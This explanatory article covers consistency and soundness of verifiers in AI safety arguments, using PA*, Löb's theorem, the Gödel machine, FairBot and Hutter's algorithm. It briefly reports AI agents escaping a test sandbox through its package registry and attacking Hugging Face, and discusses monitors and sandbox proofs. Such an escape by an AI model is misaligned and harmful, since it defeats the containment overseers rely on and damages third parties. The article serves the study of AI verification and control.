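# Soundness and consistency of verifiers in AI safety arguments

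## What it means for a verifier to be right

In AI safety, a verifier is whatever accepts or rejects a claim on which a safety argument depends. It may be a proof checker (a program that decides whether every line of a formal proof follows the rules), an agent's own search for proofs, a test suite, a human reviewer, or an AI model that judges another model's work. A verifier can be "right" in several senses, some much stronger than others. Arguments often start from the assumption that the verifier is consistent, meaning that it never contradicts itself, but later rely on the stronger assumption that whatever it accepts is true.

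Proof checkers are the easiest place to see the difference, because mathematical logic has exact definitions for most of the properties involved. Suppose a company wants to run AI agents inside a sandbox (a computing environment closed off from the outside), and an engineer has produced a formal proof that nothing inside can get out. The case for switching the agents on has four steps:

1. The checker accepted the proof.
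2. So a proof of "no run ever escapes" exists in T, the theory (a set of axioms and rules) that the checker implements.
3. So the statement is true of the formal model of the sandbox.
4. So the deployed sandbox is safe.

Getting from step 1 to step 2 requires checker soundness, which means that the program accepts only genuine proofs in T. Getting from step 2 to step 3 requires an assumption about T. Theory soundness, which means that T proves only true statements, is always enough, but for a claim like "no run ever escapes", consistency is enough. Getting to step 4 requires that the specification, which is the formal statement of what the system must never do, captures what people mean by an escape, and that the deployed system can do nothing that the model cannot. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, set out these four conditions and point out that the proof establishes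 none of them.

Kang and Kim's example of a bad fit between model and machine is a real escape. In July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model got out of an isolated test environment through its package registry, the one component with limited internet access, and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The sandbox had been tested but not proved safe. The tests treated the registry only as a channel for fetching packages, but an agent could also make the real registry send requests from the server side. Kang and Kim argue that a proof based on the same model of the registry would have been valid and the agents would still have escaped.

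When a human or an AI judge replaces the checker, there is usually no exact definition of a correct acceptance. The natural measure is then a false-acceptance rate, which is the probability that the judge accepts a wrong claim drawn from a stated source. The definition has to include the source because a rate for honest mistakes may not hold for claims that someone has designed to get past the judge.

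### Theories, proofs and truth

A machine can use a theory if a mechanical procedure can recognise the theory's axioms and tell when a step applies one of its rules correctly. A proof is then a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that a machine can therefore always decide whether a given list is a proof. For most interesting theories, however, no procedure can decide in general whether a statement has a proof.

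The standard theory of the natural numbers is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Seven of its axioms fix the basic behaviour of zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication; one of them is x + 0 = x. These seven alone form a weak theory called Robinson arithmetic, or Q. PA adds induction, the principle that if a property holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. Induction is an infinite family of axioms, one for each property the language can express, but a program can easily check whether a formula belongs to the family.

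Claims about what a program does in a sandbox can be stated in arithmetic, because programs, inputs, records of a run and proofs are all finite strings of symbols, and such strings can be encoded as numbers. "Program P, on input x, violates the rule within s steps" therefore becomes a statement about numbers, and so does "this string is a proof of that formula in PA". A statement of arithmetic is true when it holds of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Whether PA proves it is a separate question, and the rest of the subject concerns how truth and provability can differ.

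A theory is consistent when it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent theory is useless as a standard because, in ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. Even a flawless checker for such a theory would accept valid proofs of both "the sandbox is safe" and "the sandbox is unsafe". The consistency of a theory T, written Con(T), is itself a statement of arithmetic, equivalent to "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T".

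### The logical form of a claim

How much a safety argument must assume about T depends on the kind of statement it is meant to establish. "No run ever reaches a forbidden state" is a universal (Π1) claim, meaning that every case passes a mechanical check. Each case is a pair of an input x and a number of steps s, and the check is to run the program on x for s steps and look for a violation. One bad run refutes the claim, but no finite number of good runs proves it, which is a familiar limitation of software testing.

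A real machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so in principle someone could examine them all. Kang and Kim accept this but argue that it makes no practical difference, because n runs to billions and the defender can visit only a tiny fraction of the states. They add that a list of checked cases covers everything only when it is known to be complete. Alan Turing's undecidability theorem shows that no single procedure can sort all programs into those that halt and those that don't, and a similar result holds for safe and unsafe programs under mild conditions. Neither result determines whether a particular program has a proof of safety.

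A proof that a program never violates a rule usually relies on an invariant, a property of the program's state that holds at the start, still holds after every possible step, and rules out a violation. For example, if a program should never open a file outside its own folder, a candidate invariant is "every open file lies in the folder". This holds at the start because no file is open. If the only instruction that opens files first checks that the path is in the folder, no step can break the invariant. Induction on the number of steps then proves that it holds in runs of any length, without anyone having to trace a run.

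An existence claim (Σ1), by contrast, is a claim that some case passes a mechanical check. Examples are "this backup job eventually finishes" and "this program has an exploit". One finished run or working exploit proves the claim. If the claim is false, though, waiting will never show that it is, since a job that is still running after a year might finish tomorrow. "T proves X" is also an existence claim, because it means that some string passes the proof check.

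Many properties people want from software fit neither description. "For every request there is a response" combines the two (Π2), since for each request the server must answer at some later time. No finite observation can prove or refute this claim, because the next request may go unanswered even after a thousand answered ones, and a request that has waited an hour may still get its answer. Engineers often add a deadline, such as "every request gets a response within 200 steps", which makes the claim universal because each case can be checked in a finite number of steps. The deadline version is a stronger promise about the server, but it requires less of the theory used to prove it.

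Two of the four conditions behind the safety argument are universal claims. "The checker accepts only genuine proofs" quantifies over every string the checker might be given, and Con(T) quantifies over every possible proof in T. Testing therefore cannot settle either condition, just as it cannot settle whether the sandbox is safe.

### Sound checkers and sound theories

Neither kind of soundness implies the other. A checker can accept an invalid proof even when its theory is sound. In July 2026 the developers of Lean (2026), a widely used proof assistant, fixed a bug in its kernel, the component that gives the final verdict on a proof. The kernel handled certain data types incompletely and bypassed a check, so a malicious program could make it accept a proof of False, and hence of anything else. The bug was in the kernel's implementation of Lean's logical rules, which never allowed such proofs.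 Step 2 would already fail in an argument that relied on the kernel's acceptance of one.

Conversely, a checker can apply the rules without error to a theory that proves falsehoods. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, presents a very short proof of the theorem that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. The proof used an extra axiom that lets Lean accept the results of compiled code without checking them, and a bug in a low-level function for cutting up strings made those results wrong. With the axiom added, the theory proved false statements, and the kernel was correct to accept the proof as valid in that theory. In this case a proof exists, but step 3 fails.

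That enlarged theory was inconsistent, which is the crudest way for a theory to be bad. A theory that proves a false equation about a computation can also prove the correct one by working through the computation, and the two results contradict each other. Subtler failures matter more for what a safety argument may assume.

### A consistent theory that proves a falsehood

We can write a program, Search, that goes through all finite strings in order, tests whether each is a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, and halts if it finds one. If PA is consistent, as practically every mathematician believes, Search runs forever. So "PA is consistent" is the universal claim that Search never halts, and "PA is inconsistent" is the existence claim that it halts at some step.

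Let PA* be PA with "PA is inconsistent" added as an axiom. If PA* contained a contradiction, then PA could refute the assumption "PA is inconsistent" and so prove its own consistency. But Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. So if PA is consistent, PA* is consistent too, even though it proves the false statement that Search halts.

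The logician Robert Solovay gave this example on a mailing list, in reply to a question about whether a consistent theory can prove a false sentence. Solovay (2004), in *PA is consistent*, added a version for readers who doubt PA itself. It replaces PA with the much weaker Q, so the argument needs only primitive recursive arithmetic, which even people with very strict standards of proof tend to accept.

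For each particular number n, PA* proves that Search has not halted by step n, by working through the computation. It also proves that Search halts at some step. These theorems cannot all be true of the ordinary numbers, but no finite set of them produces a formal contradiction, because ruling out any finite number of steps leaves later ones open. Logicians call such a theory ω-inconsistent. Its axioms hold in certain non-standard structures, which contain the ordinary numbers followed by extra "infinite" ones, and in these structures Search halts at one of the extra numbers.

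The error carries over to software. If a shutdown routine runs Search and then cuts the power, PA* proves that the routine cuts the power. A sound checker for PA* accepts the proof, and PA* is consistent, but Search never halts, so the power stays on. If a server runs Search before each reply, PA* likewise proves that every request gets a response, although none does.

PA* lacks Σ1-soundness, the property that every existence claim the theory proves is true. This property is strictly stronger than consistency and strictly weaker than full soundness. If a theory has it, we can trust its proofs about the shutdown routine and the server. A theory that proves "every request gets a response" also proves that request 17 gets one, which is an existence claim, and the same goes for every other request. Universal claims, such as "no run of the sandbox escapes", need only consistency. If PA* proved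 that claim and some run did escape, PA* would also prove that the run escapes, because the run can be checked step by step, and PA* would be inconsistent. But PA* is consistent if PA is, so in that case the universal claims it proves are true.

PA* also shows why adding a true assumption about a theory can be harmful. PA* has all the axioms of PA, so any contradiction in PA would also be a contradiction in PA*, and PA* can prove this. Since PA* also proves that PA is inconsistent, it proves its own inconsistency. Adding the true statement "PA* is consistent" as an axiom therefore produces a contradiction, while adding the false statement "PA* is inconsistent" does not. Oxford University Press (2016) published both observations on its blog as a puzzle about theories in general, but they also matter in practice for safety arguments. Someone who is sure only that T is consistent cannot safely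 add that belief to T as an axiom, because doing so safely requires T to be free of at least one other kind of error.

### Löb's theorem and Gödel's theorem

It is natural to infer X from "T proves X". Let □X be the arithmetical statement "there is a proof of X in T". Does T itself prove "if □X, then X"?

The question grew out of a puzzle that the logician Leon Henkin posed in 1952. Gödel had built a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked whether a theory T with enough arithmetic proves a sentence equivalent to its own provability. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that it does. At a referee's suggestion, he stated the result in a more general form, now known as Löb's theorem: if T proves "if □X, then X", then T proves X.

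Let X be the statement that no run ever escapes the sandbox. Before anyone has proved X, an engineer might want to prove in T that if T proves X, then X is true. By Löb's theorem, T proves this conditional only if T also proves X. We can therefore move from step 2 to step 3 of the safety argument inside T only for statements that T proves anyway.

The proof uses three facts about provability, which hold for PA and for stronger theories with a natural definition of proof:

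- (P1) If T proves X, then T proves □X. A proof is a finite object, and T can verify the check on it.
- (P2) T proves that if □(X → Y) and □X, then □Y. Put the two proofs end to end and add one line.
- (P3) T proves that if □X, then □□X. This is P1 carried out within T itself, and *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a textbook chapter on these results, puts the full argument at about a dozen tedious pages.

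It also uses the diagonal lemma, Gödel's device for self-reference. By this lemma, for any property that the language of T can express, there is a sentence that T proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property.

Assume that T proves □X → X. Norrish's lecture slides, *Gödel II*, derive X in ten lines, each of which is a theorem of T.

1. L ↔ (□L → X). The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence L for which this holds.
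2. L → (□L → X). This is one half of line 1.
3. □(L → (□L → X)). Apply P1 to line 2.
4. □L → □(□L → X). Apply P2 to line 3.
5. □L → (□□L → □X). Apply P2 again, on the right-hand side.
6. □L → □X. By P3, □L already gives □□L.
7. □L → X. Combine line 6 with the assumption □X → X.
8. L. Line 7 is the right-hand side of line 1.
9. □L. Apply P1 to line 8.
10. X. This follows from lines 7 and 9.

The assumption is used only once, at line 7. Without it the argument stops at line 6, with the harmless result that if L has a proof then so does X. Löb added, again at the referee's suggestion, that the same reasoning gives a paradox in ordinary language. Take the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A", where A is any sentence. Suppose it is true. Then what it states holds, and so A is true. This shows that if the sentence is true, then so is A, which is exactly what the sentence states. The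 sentence is therefore true, and A follows. Because ordinary language always allows the step from "it is true that A" to "A", this reasoning proves every sentence, including false ones. In arithmetic the corresponding step from □X to X is an extra assumption, and the theorem shows that a system can prove this assumption only if it can prove X itself.

Gödel's second theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which X is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Con(T) is the statement ¬□(0 = 1). Since T refutes 0 = 1, this is equivalent in T to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If T proves Con(T), it therefore proves this conditional, and by Löb's theorem it proves 0 = 1. So if T is consistent, it does not prove Con(T).

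Gödel's second incompleteness theorem concerns only what can be proved within T. It doesn't stop mathematicians from having good reasons to believe that T is consistent, or from proving it in another theory, although a proof in a stronger theory is unlikely to reassure someone who doubts T. A proof of T's consistency within T would be poor evidence anyway, since an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. The theorem also depends on how "provable" is defined. The logician J. Barkley Rosser defined a variant that counts a proof of X only if no proof of X's negation has a smaller code number. For a consistent theory, this variant gives the same theorems as the usual definition, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theory can prove its own "consistency" in Rosser's sense. An agent that announces a proof of its own consistency may therefore have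 proved very little, depending on how its code defines proof.

Anyone who wants to use T's reliability as a formal premise has to add it to T, either as Con(T), the statement that T is consistent, or as one of the stronger reflection principles. These principles form a hierarchy of axiom schemes under which whatever T proves is true, for some class of statements or for all of them. The resulting theory, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency either.

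## The view that consistency is enough

The least demanding position is that a safety argument needs to assume only that T is consistent, as long as T can verify finite computations and the argument relies only on universal claims. The idea comes from the mathematician David Hilbert, who wanted to justify mathematics about infinite objects to people who distrusted it.

Raatikainen (2003) points out that Hilbert held, in 1900 and again in 1904, that consistency was enough to guarantee that the sets of natural and real numbers exist. Zach, in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, finds the same view in Hilbert's correspondence with the logician Gottlob Frege: if a set of axioms is consistent, the structure it describes exists, and this justifies using the axioms. PA*, the consistent theory that wrongly proves that Search halts, shows why this standard is too low for software. The structure PA*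 describes is non-standard, but a real shutdown routine has to cut the power after a finite number of steps.

Hilbert used consistency for a narrower purpose in the programme he announced in 1921. Mathematicians would write out classical mathematics as a formal theory and then prove, by elementary "finitary" reasoning about strings of symbols, that the theory never yields a contradiction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, the statements Hilbert regarded as meaningful from this elementary standpoint include simple equations such as 2 + 3 = 3 + 2 and general statements such as "1 + n = n + 1 for any given n". The general statements are universal claims, and so is the claim that a theory is consistent. If consistency guarantees that the universal claims a theory proves are true, even someone who doubts that infinite sets exist can use such sets to prove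 facts about finite objects. Georg Kreisel, a logician who re-examined the programme in the 1950s, stressed this guarantee, but also stressed how little a consistency proof alone establishes about other kinds of claim. Gödel's second theorem ended the hope of an elementary consistency proof but did not undermine the guarantee.

### Why a consistent theory gets universal claims right

The short argument about PA*'s universal claims works for any consistent theory T that can verify finite computations. Whenever a program does something within a definite number of steps, such a theory proves that it does by working through the machine's successive states. Even the weak theory Q can do this. Suppose that T proves "no run ever escapes the sandbox" and that this statement is false.

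1. Since the statement is false, some particular run escapes. Say that input 17 leads to an escape at step 4,000.
2. That run is a finite computation, so T proves "input 17 leads to an escape at step 4,000".
3. T also proves that no run ever escapes, and therefore that input 17 does not lead to an escape at step 4,000.
4. T has now proved a statement and its negation, which is impossible if T is consistent.

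So the statement is true, whether or not T's other theorems are true. Even if T proves false existence claims, as PA* does, or includes controversial axioms about enormous infinite sets, its universal theorems will still be true. Consistency is also necessary, because an inconsistent theory proves every universal claim, including the false ones.

The argument uses consistency as one general statement about all proofs. The logician Sergei Artemov has defended a weaker reading, which treats consistency as a collection of separate statements, one for each proof. PA can prove every one of them. *Provability of Consistency*, a post on a mailing list for logicians, objects that these separate statements do not support the argument when it is carried out inside PA. In a non-standard structure, the escape might happen at an infinite step. The proof of the contradiction would then have an infinite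 code number, and none of the separate statements rules out such a proof.

### Safety as a universal claim

Kang and Kim apply the theorem to AI. A proof of safety in T replaces the universal claim that the sandbox is safe with the universal claim that T is consistent. Kang and Kim think this is an improvement because each new sandbox comes with a new safety claim that nobody has studied, while every proof in a standard theory relies on the same consistency claim, which logicians have been studying for a century.

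The trade is worthwhile only if the engineers choose T before they consider the sandbox, and Kang and Kim include this requirement in their definition of assurance. Otherwise, an engineer could add "this sandbox is safe" to PA as an axiom and prove it in one line. The theorem still applies to the enlarged theory, but it no longer helps. If the sandbox is unsafe, PA can prove that it is, so the enlarged theory is inconsistent. To know that the enlarged theory is consistent, the engineer would already have to know that the sandbox is safe.

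Even good testing can't replace the proof in general. Kang and Kim consider a search in which an AI model proposes possible exploits, a mechanical check tries each one, and a stopping rule determines when to stop looking. Any exploit the search reports is real. But whatever computable proposer and stopping rule the tester uses, there are infinitely many unsafe programs for which the search stops without finding an exploit. If there were only finitely many, a table could correct those answers, and the corrected procedure would sort all programs into safe and unsafe, which the undecidability result rules out. This holds even for a model trained on every exploit ever written. However, the result concerns all programs taken together, and doesn't establish how likely a strong search is to miss a flaw in one particular sandbox.

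Another way to avoid proving anything about a program is to put a monitor around it that blocks every forbidden step. Kang and Kim reply that a monitor blocks only what passes through it. The argument now depends on every path out of the sandbox going through the monitor. Engineers can check this directly if they can list all the paths; if they can't, it is another universal claim.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows the gap between testing and proof for agents whose context, the material they have in view, has a maximum length. The paper constructs an agent that works through every possible full context before it repeats one. A verifier that can only run this agent, and that observes fewer than all of these contexts, misses at least one that the agent will reach, and the agent could misbehave there. A verifier that can read the agent's description can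 decide whether the agent is safe, because an agent that makes no forbidden request within (B + 3)ᴸ rounds never will, where L is the length of the context and B is a further bound in the paper's model. The memory needed grows only moderately with the size of the problem, but for L = 100 the bound is at least 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, rounds. In practice, a short proof that relies on the consistency of T is therefore still the only way to cover every case.

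### Existence claims and deadlines

The four-step argument needs a finite counterexample, so it fails for existence claims such as "Search halts", which no finite computation can refute. These claims, and mixed ones like "every request gets a response", require Σ1-soundness.

Hilbert's school asked only for consistency, but its method would have proved this stronger property if it had worked. Hilbert's formal proofs used terms that stand for "a number with property A, if there is one", and he hoped to replace each term with an actual numeral. Zach describes the simplest case, a supposed proof of 0 = 1 with only one such term. The method first replaces the term with 0 everywhere. The axioms for the term then all take the form "if t has property A, then 0 has property A", for various numbers t. If they are all true, nothing more is needed. If one is false, then that t has property A, and its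 value can replace the term instead. Either way, the result is a proof of 0 = 1 from true statements about particular numbers, which is impossible. Kripke (2021) observes in *The Collapse of the Hilbert Program* that a method of this kind, if it worked for every proof, would show the theory to be 1-consistent, another name for Σ1-sound.

Engineers can often avoid the stronger assumption by setting a deadline. The 200-step deadline on the server's replies turns "at some later time" into a finite list of steps to check, so if a consistent T proves the deadline version, it is true. Hilbert gave an example of the same logic. For a particular large prime p, "There is a prime between p + 1 and p! + 1" is only an abbreviation for a long finite list of alternatives (p + 1 is prime, or p + 2 is prime, and so on up to p! + 1), though it looks like an existence claim. The server has to meet a stricter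 requirement when there is a deadline, but this is usually worthwhile because a reply that could take arbitrarily long is of little use.

The deadline may depend on the request, so that longer requests get more time, but someone must be able to calculate it. Asking for a definite number of steps exposes PA*'s false theorem about the shutdown routine, because PA* can refute any number proposed. Asking only for a formula might not expose it, because "the number of steps that Search takes to halt" would qualify as a deadline in PA*, which proves that this number exists.

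If a false theorem predicts an event without giving a deadline, its users may never discover that it is false. If a theory is inconsistent, a program that lists its theorems will eventually print a statement and its negation, so users have a chance of noticing the problem. PA* is consistent, so a company could search its verifier's output forever without finding a contradiction. Watching the shutdown routine doesn't help either. The routine never turns the power off, but no observed step contradicts the theorem that it will do so later.

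### The Gödel machine

Several published guarantees for AI agents assume that some theory is consistent or sound, and they show how the two assumptions differ. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its proof searcher, once it proves that the rewrite is worthwhile. Its proofs use a formal system, A, whose axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, the environment, the rewards and a utility function, such as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. The program searches for a candidate rewrite and a proof of a "target theorem", which states that switching to the rewrite at a given time has higher utility than continuing with the current code. If it finds the proof in time, it switches.

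Schmidhuber's Theorem 4.1 states that such a rewrite is globally optimal, meaning that making it now has higher utility than waiting for the search to find something else. Continuing with the current code includes anything the search might find later, so the target theorem already compares the rewrite with all those alternatives. But this helps only if the target theorem is true, and the only assumption Theorem 4.1 makes about A is "consistency of the underlying formal system". Whether consistency is enough depends on what the utilities are like, leaving aside whether a Gödel machine can approve successors that themselves rely on A.

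In the simplest case, the machine has a known lifetime, the environment is a known deterministic program and the rewards are whole numbers. Simulating the machine twice, once with the rewrite and once without, then gives both utilities. If A proved that the rewrite scores higher when it doesn't, the two simulations would also give a proof in A of the opposite, and A would be inconsistent. Consistency is therefore enough in this case to rule out such a false proof.

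In an uncertain environment, a utility may be a real number that a program can approximate as closely as anyone likes but never write out in full. Let a be the utility of switching and b the utility of staying, and suppose that for each n a program can calculate fractions aₙ and bₙ that lie within 2⁻ⁿ of a and b. Then:

- a ≥ b means that for every n, aₙ − bₙ ≥ −2¹⁻ⁿ;
- a > b means that for some n, aₙ − bₙ > 2¹⁻ⁿ.

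"At least as good" is therefore a universal claim, while "strictly better" is an existence claim. Schmidhuber's main target theorem uses the strict version, but he also gives a relaxed one with ≥, under which the machine rewrites itself as soon as it has proved that the change will not make things worse. Consistency guarantees that the relaxed version is true if proved, but it does not guarantee this for the strict one. Suppose switching earns a bonus of 2⁻ⁿ if Search halts at step n, and no bonus if Search never halts. PA* proves that the bonus is positive, but it is actually zero because Search never halts. This mistake leads at worst to a pointless rewrite, because a system that proves a > b will normally also prove a ≥ b, which consistency guarantees is true.

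The damage can be greater if the utility function counts rewards in full however late they arrive. Suppose that the current code will collect 1 point now, while a candidate rewrite runs Search and collects 100 points when Search halts. If A contains PA*, it proves that the rewrite is worth 100 points. The machine switches and never collects anything, even though A is consistent. A fixed lifetime prevents this, since PA* can verify that Search is still running when the lifetime ends. Discounting has the same effect. If a reward loses 1% of its value with each step of delay, 100 points are worth less than 1 point after about 460 steps, and PA* can verify that Search does not halt that soon. Schmidhuber also allows environments whose probabilities are only "limit-computable", meaning that a program's estimates of them eventually settle, but nobody can calculate when. Comparisons between such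 utilities are not, in general, universal claims, even in the relaxed version.

None of this helps if A's axioms about the physical world are false. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms states that a 64-bit instruction pointer, which holds the address of the next instruction, increases by one at each step unless there is a jump or an overflow. If a stray particle flips a bit in the pointer, the axiom is false of that machine, but A may still be consistent. The argument for universal claims fails at its second step, because A can derive what a program does from its code, but not that a particle has hit the chip.

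Observations can make A inconsistent. The Gödel machine's state2theorem instruction reads part of the memory and adds its contents to the current proof as a theorem. If those contents contradict an axiom, every target theorem has a proof, including any that recommends a disastrous rewrite. Schmidhuber guards against one source of contradiction by making the instruction refuse to read memory that might change during the reading. He also suggests that a realistic machine should treat its hardware as probabilistic. A surprising observation then need not contradict A if A gave the expected outcome a probability below 1. This prevents the inconsistency, but a false axiom can then keep supporting bad rewrites without producing a contradiction that would reveal it.

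### FairBot

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies agents that use proofs to decide whether to trust one another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016), both players get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The agents are programs that can read each other's source code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects.

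Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, although each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, so it seems that neither can go first. Critch reports that the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen face this question all got it wrong at first. By FairBot's definition, PA proves that if PA proves that they both cooperate, then they both cooperate. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that they both cooperate, and each FairBot finds the proof.

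An agent is unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues state that FairBot is unexploitable "presuming that Peano Arithmetic is sound". In their setting, consistency would not have been enough. Suppose FairBot looks for proofs in PA* instead of PA and plays against SearchBot, which runs Search and cooperates if Search halts. SearchBot therefore cooperates only if PA is inconsistent. PA* proves that SearchBot cooperates, so FairBot cooperates. But Search never halts, so SearchBot never cooperates and FairBot gets 0.

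Barasz and colleagues treat a program that never halts as defecting, even though it never makes a move. This is because their agents are formulas of arithmetic, and an agent defects whenever its formula is false. They also mention a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA*, and point out that it cooperates with a FairBot that uses PA plus "PA is consistent". They are right that agents with incompatible theories can cooperate, but the FairBot that uses PA* has no protection against SearchBot.

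If every opponent has to answer after finitely many steps, consistency is enough. Suppose T proves that the opponent cooperates, but the opponent runs for 9,000 steps and defects. T can also prove that the opponent defects by verifying those steps, so T is inconsistent. T doesn't have to prove in advance that the opponent will halt, as long as the opponent does halt. Critch's version of FairBot meets this condition because it only checks proofs up to a fixed length k, so it always halts. He proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two such agents still cooperate when k is large enough. But the proof that an opponent defects may be much longer than k, so it isn't enough for T to have no contradictions among the proofs that FairBot can check.

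Another weakness of FairBot is that it cooperates even with programs that always cooperate, when it could defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and PA plus Con(PA) proves that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. The second condition needs the stronger theory when the opponent is FairBot. FairBot defects against the always-defecting program because PA does not prove that this program cooperates. But PA cannot prove that it lacks such a proof, because proving that any statement is unprovable in PA would also prove that PA is consistent. So PrudentBot can cooperate with FairBot only by assuming that PA is consistent.

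### Hutter's algorithm

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes another program that acts on proofs, and this one has a deadline built in. The user supplies a program p* that solves some problem, perhaps very slowly. Hutter's algorithm then runs three processes in parallel:

- One goes through all the proofs in T and picks out those showing that some program p always gives the same answer as p* and takes at most t(x) steps on input x. It gets 10% of the computing time.
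- Another, also with 10%, calculates the time limits t(x) for the input that the user wants to solve.
- The third, with the remaining 80%, runs whichever program has the lowest time limit so far, and prints the answer when that program finishes.

If T proves that a program is correct and runs within time t(x), Hutter's algorithm takes at most about five times t(x), plus a multiple of the time needed to calculate t(x), plus a constant. The constant grows exponentially with the length of the proof, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

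When p* is a program that always halts, the consistency of T guarantees the right answer. Before the algorithm relies on p, it has calculated the time limit as a specific number, such as 5,000. If p were still running at step 5,000, T could prove this, contradicting its theorem about the time limit. If p finished with a different answer from p*, T could prove the results of both runs, contradicting its theorem that the two programs agree. Hutter also allows the user to supply a formal specification instead of a program. Then a finite computation may not expose a wrong answer, and the argument fails.

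Chen, Flum and Müller show in *Consistency and Optimality* that a similar algorithm is correct if and only if T is consistent. They consider yes-or-no problems that some known program solves but no program can solve in polynomial time (roughly, quickly). Their algorithm takes each program that T proves correct, runs it alongside the known program, and accepts whichever answer comes first. The known program guarantees that an answer always arrives, since a merely consistent T may be wrong that the other program halts on every input. If the other program gave a wrong answer, T could verify this in finitely many steps, which would contradict its proof that the program is correct. So if T is consistent, all the answers are right. If T is inconsistent, it also proves the correctness of a program that immediately says yes to everything, which makes the whole algorithm too fast to be a correct solution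 to the problem.

Hutter credits the computer scientist Peter van Emde Boas with pointing out that the proof that Hutter's algorithm is correct cannot be formalised in T. If it could, T would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. The algorithm is therefore missing from its own list of provably correct programs. Chen and colleagues showed that, if T includes certain basic truths of arithmetic, an extension of T proves that their own algorithm solves the problem if and only if the extension also proves Con(T). Anyone who trusts their algorithm is therefore already relying on Con(T), which has to come from outside T.

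## The view that trusting a theory means accepting its soundness

If Con(T) has to come from outside T, the obvious source is whatever persuaded people to accept T. It would be odd to reason from the axioms of PA every day while suspecting that they lead to falsehoods. The philosopher Walter Dean coined the term "implicit commitment thesis" for the claim that anyone who accepts a theory is thereby committed to further statements that the theory cannot prove, usually statements of its soundness. If the thesis is right, an engineer who accepts the checker's theory can trust its proofs about both shutdown routines and escapes, with no separate assumption for either.

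### Local and uniform reflection

*Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (Halbach 2026) lists four reflection principles, which are statements that T is sound. As before, □X means that T proves X.

- Con(T): T does not prove 0 = 1.
- Local reflection: □X → X, with one axiom for each sentence X.
- Uniform reflection: for every number n, if T proves F(n), then F(n). There is one axiom for each property F.
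- Global reflection: every sentence that T proves is true. This is a single statement, but it needs a predicate for truth, which arithmetic cannot define for all its own sentences.

Local reflection has one axiom for "if T proves that update 17 is safe, then update 17 is safe" and another for update 18. Uniform reflection covers all updates with a single axiom, including those that nobody has written yet, so it can justify a general policy of installing whatever the checker approves. Over PA, uniform reflection is equivalent to the principle that if T proves F(n) for each number n, then F holds of every number.

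By Löb's theorem, a consistent T proves □X → X only when it proves X. Halbach also gives a shorter argument that T cannot prove every instance of □X → X. Let G be Gödel's sentence, which T proves equivalent to ¬□G, and suppose that T proves □G → G. By the definition of G, T also proves □G → ¬G. So T proves ¬□G, and therefore G. Since this proof of G can be checked within T, T also proves □G, which contradicts its consistency.

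### Reasons for accepting the thesis

The logician Solomon Feferman wrote in 1991 that the acceptability of certain stronger systems is "implicit in acceptance of the starting theory". The usual argument is that the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, so by induction on the length of proofs every theorem is true. This argument works for PA, but it uses a concept of truth and an induction principle for that concept, and PA has neither. The commitment to soundness therefore seems to come from PA together with a theory of truth.

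In *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*, Brauer (2022) tries to defend this view without using the concept of truth. Brauer calls a person mathematically certain of a statement if there are no mathematical grounds for doubting it. Suppose someone is certain of T's axioms but has mathematical grounds for doubting □X → X. Then there must be a plausible situation in which T proves X but X fails. Since X follows from the axioms, at least one axiom would also fail in that situation, and there are no grounds for thinking this could happen. So certainty about T extends to its local reflection principle, then to that of the enlarged theory, and so on.

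This argument applies only to theories that people are certain of, and only if they can describe the axioms they accept. Brauer offers the weak theory Q as a clear case. With grounds weaker than certainty, the argument needs the principle that anyone justified in believing the axioms is also justified in believing whatever the axioms prove. That would make it impossible to be justified in believing an inconsistent theory. This is a strong claim, because Frege arguably had good reasons for his axioms, which turned out to be inconsistent.

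The philosopher Leon Horsten asks for less than certainty about a theory's soundness. On his account, the project of reasoning in a theory presupposes that the theory is sound, and people engaged in such a project are entitled to its presuppositions without justifying them first. Brauer points out that entitlement is generally thought to be weaker than justification. A default entitlement to believe that a verifier is right does not give readers of a safety argument the evidence they want.

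Mateusz Łełyk and Carlo Nicolai turned the thesis into a formal framework, which *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) summarises. The framework has two main rules. One is that different ways of writing down the same theory carry the same commitments if their equivalence is easy to verify. The other is that if a theory's axioms verifiably include F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on, anyone who accepts the theory is committed to "F holds of every number".

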